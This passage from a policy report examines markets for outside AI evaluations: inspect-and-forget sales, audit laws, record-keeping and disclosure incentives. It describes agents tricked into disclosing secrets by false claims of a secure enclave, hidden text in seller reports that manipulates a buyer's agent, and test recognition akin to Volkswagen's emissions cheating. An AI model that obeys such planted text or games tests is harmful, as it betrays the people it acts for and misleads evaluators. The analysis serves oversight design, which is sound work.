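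They prove that the buyer's expected payoff, calculated before it sees any offers, is at least as high under this procedure as under any other that bases each decision only on the offers made for that decision and the information already bought. The proof assumes that the buyer reasons ideally and takes the offers as given, so it does not show that sellers will supply the missing context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for the protocol, but they consider it unsuitable where information is very expensive for sellers to generate and they cannot simply look it up. This seriously limits its use for AI evaluations, because checking a claim about a model often requires another test, and only the developer may be able to grant the necessary access.

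Agents can also misjudge the protocol itself. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to act for an inventor answering questions from an investor. They varied what the models knew about the security of the conversation, and another model scored how much each reply gave away, from 0 to 1. Over 2,000 runs, the average scores were:

- 0.30 when the prompt described an ordinary environment;
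- 0.45 when the prompt claimed that the agent was in a secure enclave;
- 0.47 when a tool also confirmed the claim;
- 0.09 when the tool reported that the check had failed.

An unsupported claim of security therefore raised disclosure by nearly half, and confirmation added very little on average, though its effect varied widely between models. Confirmation more than doubled disclosure by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but cut it by about 71% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All ten models became more guarded after a failed check. The enclave and its proofs were simulated, and newer models may do better, but a dishonest buyer could evidently get some agents to disclose information by telling them they were safe. It would be wiser to have ordinary software verify the attestation before the agent receives the report.

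The seller can attack the buyer's agent too. A report might contain hidden text stating that the finding is extremely valuable, like the hidden instructions in the Gray Swan contest described earlier. The spending limit caps the loss from any one purchase but doesn't prevent the attack. Using the developer's own model as the inspector adds another risk, because a model with a serious flaw may evaluate a report about that flaw poorly.

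### Keeping the test secret from the developer

The evaluator needs to protect the test as well as the finding. The developer would like to see the questions, the scoring method and the model's answers to judge whether the result is sound. But a developer that has seen the questions can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next model's score will then be a poor measure of its abilities. If the questions leak, the evaluator also can't spread the cost of building the test over later evaluations.

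*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a mutual privacy problem, in which the developer and the evaluator each need something that the other wants to keep private. The developer wants to protect the model's weights, design and training methods. The evaluator wants to protect its methods and its questions, which may themselves be dangerous if they concern weapons or hacking. The paper compares this problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars recognised the official test from inputs such as steering position and speed, and ran their emission controls properly only during the test.

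Evaluators usually reach a proprietary model through the developer's interface, so the developer can in principle record every question. Some developers offer not to keep such records, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify that none were kept. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

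Letting the developer see an evaluator's tests and methods can improve the evaluation. After an early evaluation by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Outside scrutiny also helps to expose bad tests. Bucknall and colleagues accept both points but think that deeper access for evaluators could replace much of the developer's help, and that an accreditation body could check evaluators' quality without publishing their questions. They also consider having a neutral intermediary see both sides' secrets, though developers may resist giving up control.

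Hiding the questions makes a result less useful for improving a model, because a developer that learns only that its model failed 12% of a test doesn't know what to fix. An evaluator could sell the failed questions separately, at a price that covers the cost of writing new ones.

### Trials with AI evaluations

Enclaves can protect both the model and the test, and a few organisations have tried this. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran with staff from Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute. They used GPT-2 (an old public model) in place of a secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a secret test. Each side reviewed and approved the code without seeing the other's data. The enclave ran the test, delivered the result and then deleted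 what remained.

The whole process took 28 minutes. The transfer and computation took just over one minute, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on and approving what to run, even though they were all on the same call. The hardware hid the model's weights but not its design, and Trask and colleagues warned that larger systems spread over many chips could leak information through the timing of their communications. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still thought such methods needed to become much more efficient to suit frontier models.

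Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first such evaluation of a proprietary model that August. The evaluators were AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unreleased questions from the institute and from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the model's answers.

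*Double Blind Evals* (2026) sets out the procedure. The two sides first agree to run an evaluation, and one of them rents the enclave. They can exchange mock versions of the model and the test to write compatible code, and then each uploads its real material. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the enclave also sign the results and publish them to a public registry. Users could then check that the model they are talking to is the one the auditor tested. The American standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on private evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

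No developer or evaluator appears to have publicly reported using an inspect-and-forget protocol to sell an evaluation result. In the pilots, the parties agreed to the evaluation in advance, and the enclave protected the model and the questions rather than a finding that had not yet been paid for. Much of the same hardware and software could hold a finished report while a developer's agent read it. The developer and evaluator would still have to agree on an agent competent to judge the report, and on what the evaluator may do with a dangerous finding that the agent declines to buy.

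## Laws and pledges that require an outside evaluation

The buyers described so far could choose not to buy an evaluation. An audit duty, which is a legal or contractual obligation to undergo an outside evaluation, removes that choice. It can create demand from developers that see no value in a test, but the quality of the evaluations they buy depends on how lawmakers write the duty.

### What compulsory demand does to price and quality

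The confident developer in the worked example, which puts the chance of a flaw at 2%, would not buy the imperfect test voluntarily. If a law imposes a $10 million penalty for releasing a model without an outside report, the developer will buy one at any price below that, but it will pick the cheapest report that satisfies the law. If the law requires only "an independent evaluation", the developer will choose a rushed test at $1 million over the careful one at $2 million, and a $200,000 review of documents over either.

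The unsure developer, which puts the chance of a flaw at 10%, would buy the careful test without a law, because when tests are sold at cost it gains $13 million from that test and only $2 million from the rushed one. A vaguely worded duty therefore changes little for developers that already wanted a good evaluation, and leads the rest to buy a poor one. Requiring a minimum scope, such as a set amount of access, time and computing, removes much of the difference in quality between the two groups' evaluations.

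Even a careful test achieves nothing if the developer ignores the result and nobody else can act on it. Suppose 2% is the right estimate and the law also forbids releasing a model that the test flags. The careful test then spares other people an expected $32 million in losses and costs the developer $5 million, because false alarms hold back sound models. Before the cost of testing, society gains $27 million, compared with less than $9 million from the rushed test.

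Complying with that stricter law would cost the developer $7 million, including the evaluator's $2 million. If the developer had only a 50% chance of paying the $10 million penalty, ignoring the law would cost $5 million on average, so the developer would skip the test.

Penalties also affect the price when evaluators are scarce. Suppose twelve developers must each get a test or pay a $10 million penalty, but evaluators can carry out only ten tests. The developers may bid the price up from $2 million to nearly $10 million, at which point two of them would lose little by paying the penalty instead. The high price would attract new evaluators, some of them incompetent. A regulator can keep out the incompetent ones by approving evaluators in advance, but this also slows the growth in supply and keeps prices high for longer.

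### What the current instruments require

| Instrument | Dates | Outside evaluation | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; fines under the AI Act possible from August 2026 | Tests of the riskiest models by qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding law |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 9, 2026; criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Optional; the state will designate expert auditors | State law, with no duty on developers to hire an auditor |
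| California AB 1405 | Signed September 9, 2026 | A registry of auditors who check compliance with state law | State law |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed September 29, 2026 | An outside check on whether internal controls work | Voluntary |

### The EU Code of Practice

The Code's chapter on safety and security comes closest to requiring an audit. It covers models with "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Developers that sign the chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. The EU does not license evaluators, so the developer makes the first judgement about who qualifies.

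There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception limits how much scarce evaluators can charge, but a developer may also fail to find an evaluator because it offers too little money or access.

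The Code also requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Some developers now grant free access voluntarily.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused. The AI Act binds all five. It requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk but does not require the evaluators to be outsiders, so a company that hasn't signed can try to show that its own testing is adequate. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million, far more than any evaluation costs. But the fine is for breaching the Act, so the Commission could not fine a developer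 merely for lacking an outside report.

### California's two laws

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency designates "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, according to the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish its criteria and set up procedures for suspending organisations that, for example, misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. An earlier version of the bill would have created a new state commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which names the non-profit Fathom as the bill's source.

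The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit, but it gives audited developers some help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. In the worked example, a flaw costs the developer an expected $40 million. If all of that were damages, and an audit reduced them by 5%, the audit would be worth $2 million to the developer, just enough to pay for the careful test. Nobody yet knows how much weight courts will give such evidence.

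SB 813 also lets a designated organisation charge the developer "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out a success fee for a pass, and may rule out useful incentives such as a bonus for finding flaws planted in test copies of a system. That bonus would depend on what the evaluator reports about the copies, so the agency would have to decide whether the report counts as a result. If a later law makes audits compulsory, market rates will also be a poor guide to what is reasonable, since a shortage of evaluators could push them far above cost.

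AB 1405 sets up a broader system, which CIO Dive describes as a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, *AB 1405* (2025), the minimum standards would apply to audits carried out under state statutes. The registry therefore matters most if other laws require audits. California's main law on advanced models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but not to pass an outside audit. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

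In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended making third-party evaluation compulsory. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. An evaluator who arrives four weeks before launch would struggle to meet this requirement. Developers would probably need an evaluator with continuous access, such as an embedded one. The recommendations are not law, and Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

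### The White House Accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems;
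- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation, though the text leaves room for later laws. Its force comes from reputation, because a company that skipped the outside check would break a public promise to the president. That may hurt a business that depends on government goodwill.

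Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Her description of the gap is still credible, because Basu says the accord fits on one page, which leaves little room for such definitions. The economics also support her concern about narrow scope, since a developer that buys an assessment only to keep a promise has little reason to pay for more than the minimum.

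The accord's outside check also differs from the one in the EU Code, which requires outsiders to produce new facts about the model. An auditor under the accord could correctly report that a developer's monitoring works as designed without testing whether the model can plan a cyberattack. SB 813 likewise defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. In Shlegeris's terms, such an audit is mostly evidence analysis.

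### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. The government would set the outcomes these regulators must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and could withdraw their licences.

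A private regulator in this system has more power than an evaluator because it also sets rules for its clients and enforces them. The system would bring private money and expertise into work that governments struggle to staff. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. The risk of losing its licence can deter a regulator from leniency if the licence is valuable enough. For example, if losing its licence would cost a regulator $50 million in future profits, it should refuse a $1 million gain from leniency when the chance of losing the licence as a result is above 2%.

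The government therefore has to be able to tell when a regulator is too lenient. It can count car accidents, but a regulator that is careless about catastrophic AI risks may have a perfect record until the first catastrophe. For those risks, the government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its outcomes, perhaps by repeating some of its tests. That would require much of the in-house expertise the system was meant to replace.

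SB 813 provides something like the licences Hadfield and Clark proposed for private regulators, but it doesn't require companies to buy the regulators' services. The November recommendations, on which Hadfield was one of four expert advisers, would add that requirement. Even then, the state would set the baseline standards, which would leave private regulators less room to compete on methods than Hadfield and Clark intended.

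### Arguments for and against a mandate

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The main argument for a mandate is that developers will not buy a test whose benefits go to other people. In the example above, a test worth $27 million to society makes the developer $5 million worse off even if the test is free, so no seller could persuade the developer to act on it. A mandate also protects careful developers from less careful rivals. A developer that waits for a better test loses sales to competitors in the meantime, and it loses fewer if they have to wait too.

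There may not be enough qualified evaluators to meet such requirements. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI will take about 520 person-days. If a law required that much work for each of 20 model releases a year, evaluators would need about 47 full-time specialists, or roughly 240 to cover five areas of risk. That would be a small profession, but the work requires rare skills, and developers compete to hire people who have them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, which includes third-party audits. It says the blueprint reads like a list of obligations, many of which depend on unstated prerequisites.

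Lawmakers could phase in the requirement, starting with limited audits and raising the standard as more evaluators qualify. Guaranteed demand would also help create the missing capacity, because evaluators can justify hiring staff and building tests if they know they will have clients. The delay is still a drawback, because California's criteria may not exist until 2028 and developers will release many new models before then.

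A mandate can also turn evaluation into box-ticking. Developers will prepare for whatever the rule lists, and evaluators will stop at the end of the list. Regulators can reduce this by requiring minimum time and access and letting the evaluator design part of the test. They can also repeat a random sample of evaluations. Repeating one careful test in ten would add an average of $200,000 to the cost of each, which seems cheap given how much less a rushed test is worth to society. But regulators need capable staff to do this well, and they would have to hire them from the same small pool that evaluators do.

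Cost is the strongest objection for small developers. A limited audit costing $300,000 to $600,000 would take 6% to 12% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $5 million, and almost none for the largest developers. Desai warns that very expensive assurance would exclude smaller firms, although her own firm would gain if more of them could afford it. The EU and California offer some relief. Small companies that sign the EU Code can ask the AI Office for support, and California's SB 813 requires the agency to accept existing audits that meet substantially similar requirements where practicable.

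Exempting small developers altogether would be riskier. Companies with few assets have less reason to test voluntarily because of the judgment-proof problem, and they can still release a dangerous model. It would make more sense to base the duty to get an evaluation on the model's capabilities and subsidise evaluations for developers that can't afford them.

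## Duties to keep records and the buyer's ability to forget

In an inspect-and-forget sale, forgetting protects the seller because a developer whose agent declines a report keeps nothing it could use without paying. But the erased copy may have been the only evidence that the agent saw a danger. If the model later harms someone, the developer can truthfully say that nobody on its staff knew of the danger.

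### One deletion, two effects

The confident developer in the worked example puts the chance of a serious flaw at 2%. Suppose an evaluator offers it a finished report that flags the model. The flag raises the developer's estimate to 14%, but it still expects to earn about $44 million by releasing the model, so its agent declines the report and forgets it.

Suppose a court would award an extra $200 million against a developer that released a flawed model after seeing such a warning. A record of the inspection would cost this developer an expected $28 million. The developer would not pay for the report, but it would pay up to $28 million to have the record erased.

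A record can also make a developer take a warning more seriously. If the extra damages exceeded about $310 million, releasing the flagged model would no longer be profitable, and a developer with the warning on file would hold the model back. At a 14% chance of a flaw, that would spare other people an expected $280 million in losses.

Deleting the copy of the report stops the developer's engineers from using it to find the flaw, but it also stops a court from using it to establish what the agent saw. The seller only needs to keep the report from the developer's staff until the developer pays, while the public needs a court or regulator to be able to read it later. A record that the developer can't open meets both needs, so the seller doesn't need complete erasure.

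### What companies have to keep

None of the rules below mentions a report that a software agent read but declined to buy, so the answers in the last column are legal inferences.

| Rule | Who must keep what | For how long | Does it cover a declined report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A non-EU developer's representative in the EU keeps the model's technical documentation | 10 years after release | Probably not |
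| EU Code of Practice, evaluations | Developers that signed keep descriptions and results of evaluations done under the safety chapter | At least 10 years after release | Probably not, unless the developer arranged the evaluation |
| EU Code of Practice, serious incidents | Developers that signed keep the relevant information they gather | At least 5 years from the record or the incident, whichever is later | Possibly, if the report describes an incident |
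| California SB 53 | Developers keep what they redact from published safety documents | 5 years | Almost certainly not |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same as in California | 5 years | Almost certainly not |
| US duty to preserve evidence | Anyone who can foresee a lawsuit keeps relevant information they control | Until the dispute ends or is no longer foreseeable | Possibly |
| US rules for financial auditors | The auditor keeps its working papers | 7 years | Not applicable to AI evaluations |

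The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing, but it sets no retention period for the developer's own file. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 mainly gave companies more time to meet separate requirements for high-risk AI systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The Code of Practice is more specific. Its safety chapter, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to keep a detailed description of evaluations "conducted pursuant to this Chapter", including the results. This wording clearly covers a test that the developer commissioned to comply with the Code, but probably not a report that a stranger wrote and offered for sale. A report by an evaluator that used the free access the Code requires after release is harder to classify, because the Code created the access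 but the developer didn't commission the test.

The Code's ten-year period for keeping records runs from the model's release. A developer that releases a model in January 2027 must keep its evaluation records until at least January 2037, and the same date applies to records of a test carried out in 2030. If a developer cancels a model before release, the period may never start, so the rule may not protect results that were bad enough to stop the release.

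Developers that signed the Code must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and be able to show them to the AI Office. Declining a report about a serious flaw could count as a key decision, but a short note might be enough to record it, and the Code sets no retention period for the note. When developers store results from outside evaluators, they may use them only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train on the test material without permission.

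Freshfields describes a similar duty in the Code's transparency chapter to keep general model documentation for ten years. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

California and New York require much less. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the California law, which requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the RAISE Act, has the same rule and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). A declined report doesn't appear in a published document, so the developer has nothing to redact. The rule would cover a report that the developer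 bought and then published in redacted form to comply with either law.

New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The listed violations include misleading statements and breaches of the developer's own safety framework, but not failure to keep records. If a developer promises in its framework to keep evaluation records, that promise would probably be enforceable.

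The first version of the RAISE Act required an annual independent audit, and the developer had to keep the summary report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Mondaq. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* adds that safety records had to be detailed enough to support an outside audit. The amended text contains neither requirement.

Even the five-year duties may not last. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws. That could affect California, New York and Illinois, the states that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as having enacted oversight of frontier AI.

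### Lawsuits and the example of financial auditors

In American federal courts, anyone who can reasonably foresee a lawsuit has to preserve relevant information, even if no AI law requires it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for it. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the information, the judge can tell the jury to assume the information was unfavourable to that party, or even decide the case against that party.

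These penalties don't apply if the other side can get the same information elsewhere. A developer whose agent erased a report therefore faces much less risk if the evaluator still has a copy.

The duty is also limited to information within a party's control. A developer could argue that it never controlled a report held in a secure enclave it couldn't open. The injured person's lawyer would reply that the developer chose the agent, wrote its instructions and agreed to the deletion. In the simulated market Rahaman and colleagues built, the marketplace controls the buyers' agents and makes them forget. A court might ask such a marketplace for the records first.

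Finance has a stronger rule. In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen destroyed many documents about its client Enron, an energy company that was collapsing. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, and regulators then required auditors of public companies to keep their working papers for seven years, including any evidence that contradicts their final conclusions. Once an audit file is complete, the auditor may add to it but not remove anything.

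This duty to keep records falls on the auditor, so the client can't end it by declining a report or cancelling the contract. The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead put their retention duties on developers, so an AI evaluator that finds a serious flaw may have no duty under them to keep its own records.

### A harmless result that the agent declines

Suppose an evaluator asks $500,000 for a report showing that a model gives no useful help to someone planning a biological attack. The developer's own tests have already shown this, so its agent declines to buy the report and forgets it.

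The company already knew the main finding, so it hardly matters here whether the agent's knowledge counts as the company's. Deleting the report is probably lawful unless the developer can foresee a lawsuit about this kind of risk. Even then, the report would mostly have helped the developer, so a judge would have little reason to suspect the developer of hiding evidence.

The agent decides what counts as harmless, and deletion makes that decision hard to check. One step of an attack described in an appendix might look trivial until another evaluator finds the next step. If the developer is later accused of ignoring a warning, it may be unable to prove that the report was reassuring.

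### A serious flaw that the agent declines

Suppose the report shows how to make the model help with attacks on hospital networks. The agent declines to buy the report because the price is above the agent's spending limit, and then forgets it.

If the agent were a human consultant, American law would often treat the developer as knowing what the consultant had learned. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, attributes an agent's knowledge to the company if it is material to the agent's duties, even if the agent never passes it on. It makes an exception when the agent owes someone else a duty to keep the fact secret, which might cover a consultant who had promised the evaluator confidentiality.

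Software is harder to fit into these rules. The Restatement treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as a legal agent. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades made by software, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew. A court that applied that approach here would attribute to the developer only what the people who instructed its software agent knew or expected.

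The best argument for attributing the agent's knowledge to the developer is that the developer acted on it. The agent weighed the report and turned it down on the developer's behalf, and it seems wrong to let the developer rely on that decision while denying that it knew the information behind it. But no employee could have repaired the flaw, because none could read the report. If courts always attributed the agent's knowledge to the developer, developers would also have a strong reason not to inspect reports.

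A court would probably look closely at the agent's instructions, though this too is inference. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. A party is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is very likely true and deliberately avoids learning it. An instruction to decline every report about a serious flaw might meet that test if the developer already strongly suspected one. An instruction to buy any finding worth more than its price would look much more innocent, although the agent would still decline some reports of flaws that mainly endanger other people.

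The duty to preserve evidence requires the developer to keep the report if it can foresee a lawsuit, but the report may be what would have made the lawsuit foreseeable. The deletion was probably proper if the agent's knowledge doesn't count as the company's, but otherwise the company may have destroyed evidence without any employee realising it. A developer that already faces claims about cyberattacks can't say a lawsuit was unforeseeable, so it shouldn't use an agent that erases reports on that subject. Whether the agent's knowledge counts as the company's also affects duties to report a known risk, which are discussed later.

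### A purchased report that the developer wants destroyed

Suppose instead that the developer buys the report about hospital networks and its engineers read it. A year later, its managers want to destroy the report. If they did, the company would still know about the flaw. The engineers could still testify, and the evaluator would still have a record of the sale.

If the developer arranged the evaluation to comply with the EU Code, it has to keep the results for ten years. If it bought an unsolicited report and used it to assess the model's risks, it would at least need a record of any key decision based on it. Victims of an attack might also sue, so the duty to preserve evidence could apply. Destroying the report to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started yet, is a crime under Sarbanes–Oxley with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

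Where no duty to keep records applies, a company can delete old files on a routine schedule. The US Supreme Court noted that such policies are common in business when it overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction in 2005. But a manager who orders the deletion of one embarrassing report would struggle to describe that as routine.

The developer might also pay the evaluator to erase its copy, as in the variant of the sale in which the seller forgets too. A private contract can't cancel the developer's legal duties. But an evaluator with no duty of its own to keep records might be free to erase them if it can't foresee a lawsuit or investigation. A rule requiring evaluators to keep records for seven years, like the one for financial auditors, would prevent this.

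### How a record changes the price

Suppose a finding is worth $10 million to a developer that would use it to repair the flaw. The evaluator has no other buyer, and the two sides split the gain evenly. If deletion is complete, the price is $5 million. A record lowers the price if it gives the developer a chance of getting the finding for free, but raises it if evidence of having declined could count against the developer in court. The price is then

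½[(1 − *q*)*v* + *L*]

where *v* is the finding's value, *q* is the chance that the developer gets it without paying, and *L* is the expected legal cost of having declined it. Without any legal cost, a 20% chance of a leak lowers the price to $4 million. If the developer can simply keep the report, *q* is 1 and the price is zero.

With perfect secrecy, the price rises to $7 million if the legal cost is $4 million, and to $12 million if the legal cost is $14 million. The second price is more than the finding is worth, so the developer would have been better off not letting its agent inspect it. Evaluators could then use inspection for extortion. The EU Code forbids developers to retaliate against outside evaluators for their testing, but artificialintelligenceact.eu lists an exception for evaluators who use findings as a threat. The exception doesn't cover disclosure under a policy agreed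 in advance. Fixing the price before inspection is a simpler safeguard, because a developer that can repair the flaw then never has to pay more than the agreed price to avoid the legal cost.

### Keeping the file with the evaluator or a neutral party

The simplest compromise is for the agent to forget the report while the evaluator keeps it. The developer gets no extra access, so *q* stays at zero and the seller loses no protection. The price might rise slightly to cover secure storage and the cost of answering court orders. The main weakness is that a dishonest evaluator could later change the report, or claim that the agent saw a page it never saw. A small evaluator could also close down or lose the file.

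A neutral party could hold a sealed copy instead, along with the agent's instructions and decision. The enclave would encrypt these before erasing its working copy, and the neutral party would release them only to a court or regulator, or after a serious incident. This gives better evidence of what happened, but the finding could also leak from the neutral party. If the developer has a 5% chance of getting the finding this way, the price falls from $5 million to $4.75 million, before counting any legal cost of having declined.

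The neutral party should keep every inspected report, including the harmless ones. If it kept only the alarming ones, the developer could infer from the existence of a sealed file that its model had a serious flaw. Splitting the decryption key between two organisations would make a leak less likely but would delay access in an emergency.

### Proving what the agent saw and what it forgot

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long, unpredictable report from its fingerprint. The enclave could give the developer and a neutral party a dated fingerprint of what the agent read. If a dispute arose years later, anyone with the evaluator's file could check whether it matched.

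A fingerprint can reveal a report's contents if they are easy to guess. If the report could only be one of 1,000 standard forms, the developer could calculate the fingerprint of each and see which one matched. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the report before the enclave calculates the fingerprint, and keeping it secret. The seller's protection is then almost complete, so the fingerprint itself doesn't lower the price. It may even raise the price a little, because the developer can no longer deny what its agent was shown. But a fingerprint is useless if the evaluator loses the original, and it doesn't show that the agent understood the report.

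Proving that the agent forgot is harder, because an empty folder on one computer doesn't rule out copies elsewhere. The best available evidence is the enclave's attestation, which lets the seller check that the attested program could send the report only to the sealed archive. Schlegel and Sun also discuss one-time programs, which run once and then destroy their secrets. Quantum physics could in theory enforce this, but practical versions need secure hardware. The secure mode on NVIDIA's Hopper chips reduces performance by at most about 7%, so this protection should add little to the price.

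### Exempting dangerous findings from deletion

The records described so far can show later that a developer's agent saw a warning, but keeping them doesn't fix the flaw. A contract could therefore exempt dangerous findings from deletion, so that the developer receives them even if its agent declines to buy.

Without compensation, this would remove the evaluator's protection for its most valuable findings. Suppose one report in ten describes a dangerous flaw worth $10 million to the developer, and the other nine are worth $200,000 each. With complete deletion and an even split of the value, the evaluator earns an average of $590,000 per report. If the developer gets the dangerous findings for free, the average falls to $90,000. An evaluator that spends $400,000 on each report would then go out of business.

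The contract could instead require the developer to buy dangerous findings at a fixed price. In this example, a price of $3.1 million would bring the evaluator's average income back to $400,000, which just covers its costs. The evaluator would then have a reason to exaggerate, so a neutral expert should decide which findings qualify. For less serious reports, the agent could still decline to buy and forget the contents, while the evaluator keeps the original and a neutral party keeps the fingerprint.

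## Duties to disclose and the decision not to test

A sealed record can hurt the developer only if a court or regulator opens it. A disclosure duty, an obligation to report results or known risks to a regulator or the public, takes effect much sooner, often as soon as the developer has the result. But a developer can't report what it doesn't know, so one that fears a bad result can avoid the duty by not running the test.

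### When even a free test costs too much

A developer that has to disclose an adverse result can't simply ignore it, as Howard's formula assumes. It should buy the test only if

*V* > *c* + *πD*

where *V* is the test's decision value, *c* is its price, *π* is the probability of an adverse result, and *D* is what disclosing one would cost the developer, for example in lost sales, lawsuits and attention from regulators.

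In the worked example, the test is worth $15 million to the developer and flags the model 17% of the time. If disclosing a flag costs $100 million, the expected cost is $17 million, so the developer refuses the test even when it is free. The developer refuses a free test whenever disclosure costs more than about $88 million ($15 million divided by 0.17). That threshold falls to about $76 million if the evaluator charges its $2 million cost, and to about $38 million at the even-split price of $8.5 million.

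The developer avoids an expected loss of $2 million by refusing the free test. It then releases the model untested, and society loses the $175 million that the test was worth.

About half of the flags in this example are false alarms, and the developer must disclose those too. A test that caught the same flaws with no false alarms would be worth $24 million and would flag only 8% of models, which would raise the turning point to $300 million. A disclosure duty therefore gives the developer an extra reason to pay for accuracy.

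Lawmakers can also reduce the cost of disclosure. If a confidential report to a regulator costs the developer $20 million instead of $100 million, the expected cost is $3.4 million. After paying $2 million for the test, the developer is still $9.6 million better off.

Giving the developer time to repair a flaw also helps. When the developer can fix any flaw for $50 million, the test is worth $23.5 million and the turning point rises to about $138 million. Customers will probably also be more forgiving of a flaw the developer has already fixed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors would give developers time to fix findings before publication. The drawback is that people already using the model don't learn about the flaw in the meantime.

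### What customers infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may reveal bad news even if no law requires it. Suppose four developers take the same safety test and score 90, 70, 50 and 30. If none of them publishes its score, customers treat each as if it had scored the average, 60. The developer with 90 does better by publishing, which leaves the other three with an average of 50. The developer with 70 publishes next, and the one with 50 follows because the last two average only 40. Customers can then work out that the silent developer scored lowest.

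The argument rests on four premises, and each of them can fail for AI evaluations:

- Customers know that the developer has a result. Many evaluations are private, so customers may not know that one took place.
- A developer can withhold a result but can't fake it. In practice, it may also be able to publish a flattering summary of a mixed report.
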